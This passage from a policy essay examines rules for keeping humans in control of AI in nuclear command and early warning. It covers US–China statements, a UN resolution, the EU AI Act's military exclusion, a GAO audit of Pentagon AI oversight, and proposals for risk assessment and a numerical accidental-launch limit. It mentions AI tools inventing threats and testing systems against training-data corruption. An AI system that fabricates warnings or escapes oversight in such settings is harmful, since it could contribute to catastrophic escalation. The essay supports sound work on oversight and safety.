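Their proposal shows that the phrase "a human decides" is ambiguous. Under decide-detect-direct, a president would have decided, but perhaps two years earlier. Someone could argue that the software only recognised the conditions and did not make what the Senate draft calls a "decision to initiate the launch". The Air Force manual also lets software send the launch signal automatically if people gave their affirmations earlier in the sequence. A legislature that wanted to exclude this would have to require a human decision after the warning arrives.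 The rule would not need to mention AI, so it would also cover a system built from 1980s electronics.

### China, the United Nations and the European Union

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was a diplomatic achievement because China had not joined the similar promise that America, Britain and France made in 2022. But Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify such commitments.

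Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

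The Lima sentence is therefore still the clearest written statement by the two governments on AI and nuclear use. Bessent's version would cover more, since "military decisions" include the conventional ones that can lead to a nuclear crisis, but it is one side's oral account, and the other side can hardly be held to it. The incident channel could add something the older controls lack. If an AI tool produced a false report about a Chinese ship, as one did in the spring of 2026, officers could use the channel to ask about the ship before sending anyone to intercept it. This would work only if both sides answered quickly and believed each other's answers.

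Most other states want a broader commitment. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of those systems until nuclear disarmament. More than 110 states voted for it. The resolution is broader than the Lima statement because it covers command systems as well as the final decision. But it is only a recommendation, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, were among the fewer than ten states that voted against it.

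Binding rules seem even further off. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported in November that the US and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons in general. Such a treaty might not cover nuclear warning anyway.

The European Union has the most detailed AI law of any major power, but the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, could therefore put AI into its warning systems without meeting any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who makes it, so a company that sold the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to the French navy would still have to meet the Act's requirements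 for its civilian business. The navy might benefit from some of the testing, but the Act would give nobody the power to inspect how the navy used the model.

### The office that would do the checking

A military's internal rules depend on people having time to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees the responsible use of AI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer handles that oversight. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

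Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports the audit's finding that by February the office had filled 3 of the 10 posts authorised for this work. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A council meant to settle problems between parts of the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explained that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended hiring the necessary staff and defining the council's roles and how often it meets.

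The audit was not about nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon's nuclear safety inspectors are separate and much better established. But those inspectors are experts in weapons, codes and the people who handle them, and approving a machine-learning filter would require someone who knows how such filters fail. The Directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the responsible AI plan, so an unfinished plan also weakens the Directive. A new statute would face the same shortage unless Congress paid for people to enforce it.

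### Proposals that go beyond "a human decides"

The Federation of American Scientists says that section 1638 is not enough because AI creates problems that keeping a human in the loop does not solve. Its proposed risk assessment would measure how often a model invents false information, using data like that it would handle in service, since public tests may not predict this. Evaluators would test the model with human operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the whole system, including the people, with known methods such as corrupting the training data.

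The assessment would be stricter for some uses than for others. AI that models how a warhead ages mostly risks leaking secrets, while AI in early warning could contribute to a war. The Federation also wants the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments. The council's members know nuclear weapons deeply, but none is there to represent AI expertise.

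This proposal would fill the gap in the public rules better than any of the bills. But the Federation would have the AI office lead the work alongside Strategic Command, and GAO has found that the office is short of staff for its existing duties. The proposal also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an evaluator could complete every test properly and still have no basis for refusing a system that a commander wanted.

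Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states supply the missing number by agreeing on a limit for the chance of accidental launch, for instance 1 in 10,000,000 per year. If all nine states just met that limit, the combined risk would be slightly under 1 in 1,000,000 per year. The limit would resemble one used for nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features for power stations, but after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they made growing use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of a large radioactive release. Operators could choose how to meet such a target.

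Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what could happen next. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI system that invents a threat. Automatic checks may catch the error, operators may catch it by looking at the original sensor data, or it may go on to shape a recommendation to strike. The annual risk from this one fault is

$$P = r \times a \times b \times c,$$

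where $r$ is the number of invented threats per year, $a$ the chance that the automatic checks miss one, $b$ the chance that operators then miss it too, and $c$ the chance that a leader then orders a launch. Suppose that $r$ is 1, $a$ is 1 in 1,000, $b$ is 1 in 200 and $c$ is 1 in 100. The risk is then 1 in 20 million per year, half of what the proposed limit allows. These figures are invented, and a real assessment would have to add up the risks from every other kind of fault.

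The calculation shows why the arrangement around an AI system matters more than the system's own accuracy. If the operators' "original" data also came through the faulty model, they could not catch the error, and $b$ would be close to 1. The risk would rise to 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit, even though the model was no less accurate and a human was still in the loop. An assessor who multiplied the failure rates measured in separate tests would miss this increase.

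Proving that a country meets such a limit would be very hard. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945. By the rule of three over $n$ used earlier for warning crews, this record rules out only accident rates above about 1 in 27 per year. Any claim of a lower rate has to rest on the model of the system. Testers could measure $a$ in a laboratory and put some bounds on $b$ with exercises, but nobody knows how to measure the chance that a particular president believes a warning. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures badly, and they would keep several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

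A precise limit could do harm if officials treated an estimate as a measurement. Someone who wanted a system approved could adjust a few uncertain probabilities until the total fell below the limit. An independent team would have to make the estimate, and sharing its range of uncertainty with people who have clearance would show how much of it was guesswork. A limit on accidental launch also doesn't cover failures to recognise an attack or deliver a genuine order. A military could meet it with a system set to avoid false alarms so strictly that it missed real attacks, so it would need a second limit for those failures.

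A numerical limit is no easier for governments to verify than a promise about human control, because Russia will not show its event trees to American analysts. The limit would mainly be useful domestically, as a standard that a nuclear safety authority applies to its own programmes. The US Department of Energy already sets numerical safety limits for warheads, and Saltini and Pan would in effect extend this approach to the information that leads to a launch. Theirs is the most demanding proposal for controlling AI in nuclear command, but it is not specific to AI. They want the rule to be technology-neutral, so it would cover a failing computer chip as well as a language model.

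### Do the rules only restate existing practice?

Supporters of the existing controls can argue that most of these rules forbid things nobody is doing. That is largely true for the launch decision, because existing procedures and locks already keep AI out of it. The table compares the rules on the launch decision, the information behind it, and durability.

| Rule | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Who can withdraw it |
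|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only for weapons with autonomous functions | Mostly outside it | The Pentagon |
| 2024 framework | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions | The president, who almost certainly did in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Not mentioned | General duties to test and control AI | The president |
| Section 1638 | Human action to carry out the president's decision | Only a general policy on safeguards | Congress |
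| Senate draft for 2027 | AI may not decide | No specific nuclear limit | Congress, if it becomes law |
| Biden–Xi statement | Human control | Not mentioned | Either government |
| UN resolution | Human control | Human control and oversight | It binds nobody |

Restating a practice can still be worthwhile if it makes the practice harder to abandon. In June 2026, a sentence that never mentioned nuclear weapons apparently ended a presidential ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Had the ban been in a statute, the administration would have needed a vote in Congress to end it, and someone would probably have noticed what the vote was about. A statute would demand little of the armed forces, because they say they have no plans to do what it would prohibit. McGiffin and Lowther's article shows that experienced people want to keep the option open, so the practice is less settled than official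 statements suggest.

Saltini and Pan think that promises about human control create "a false sense of security", since a government can keep them while its warning system becomes less safe. After banning AI launches, Congress might well feel that it had dealt with the subject. This is a reason to treat the Senate's ban as a modest protection against a future change of policy, and to keep asking for other safeguards.

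New rules for AI in nuclear warning and advice would mostly add to existing rules rather than repeat them, at least on the public record. No published American rule limits false warnings, requires that an officer have access to sensor data that no AI model has altered, or specifies who must be told when AI helped write an intelligence assessment. Secret directives may do some of this. If so, the Pentagon could easily demonstrate the overlap by showing them to the congressional committees that are now drafting rules without knowing what already exists.
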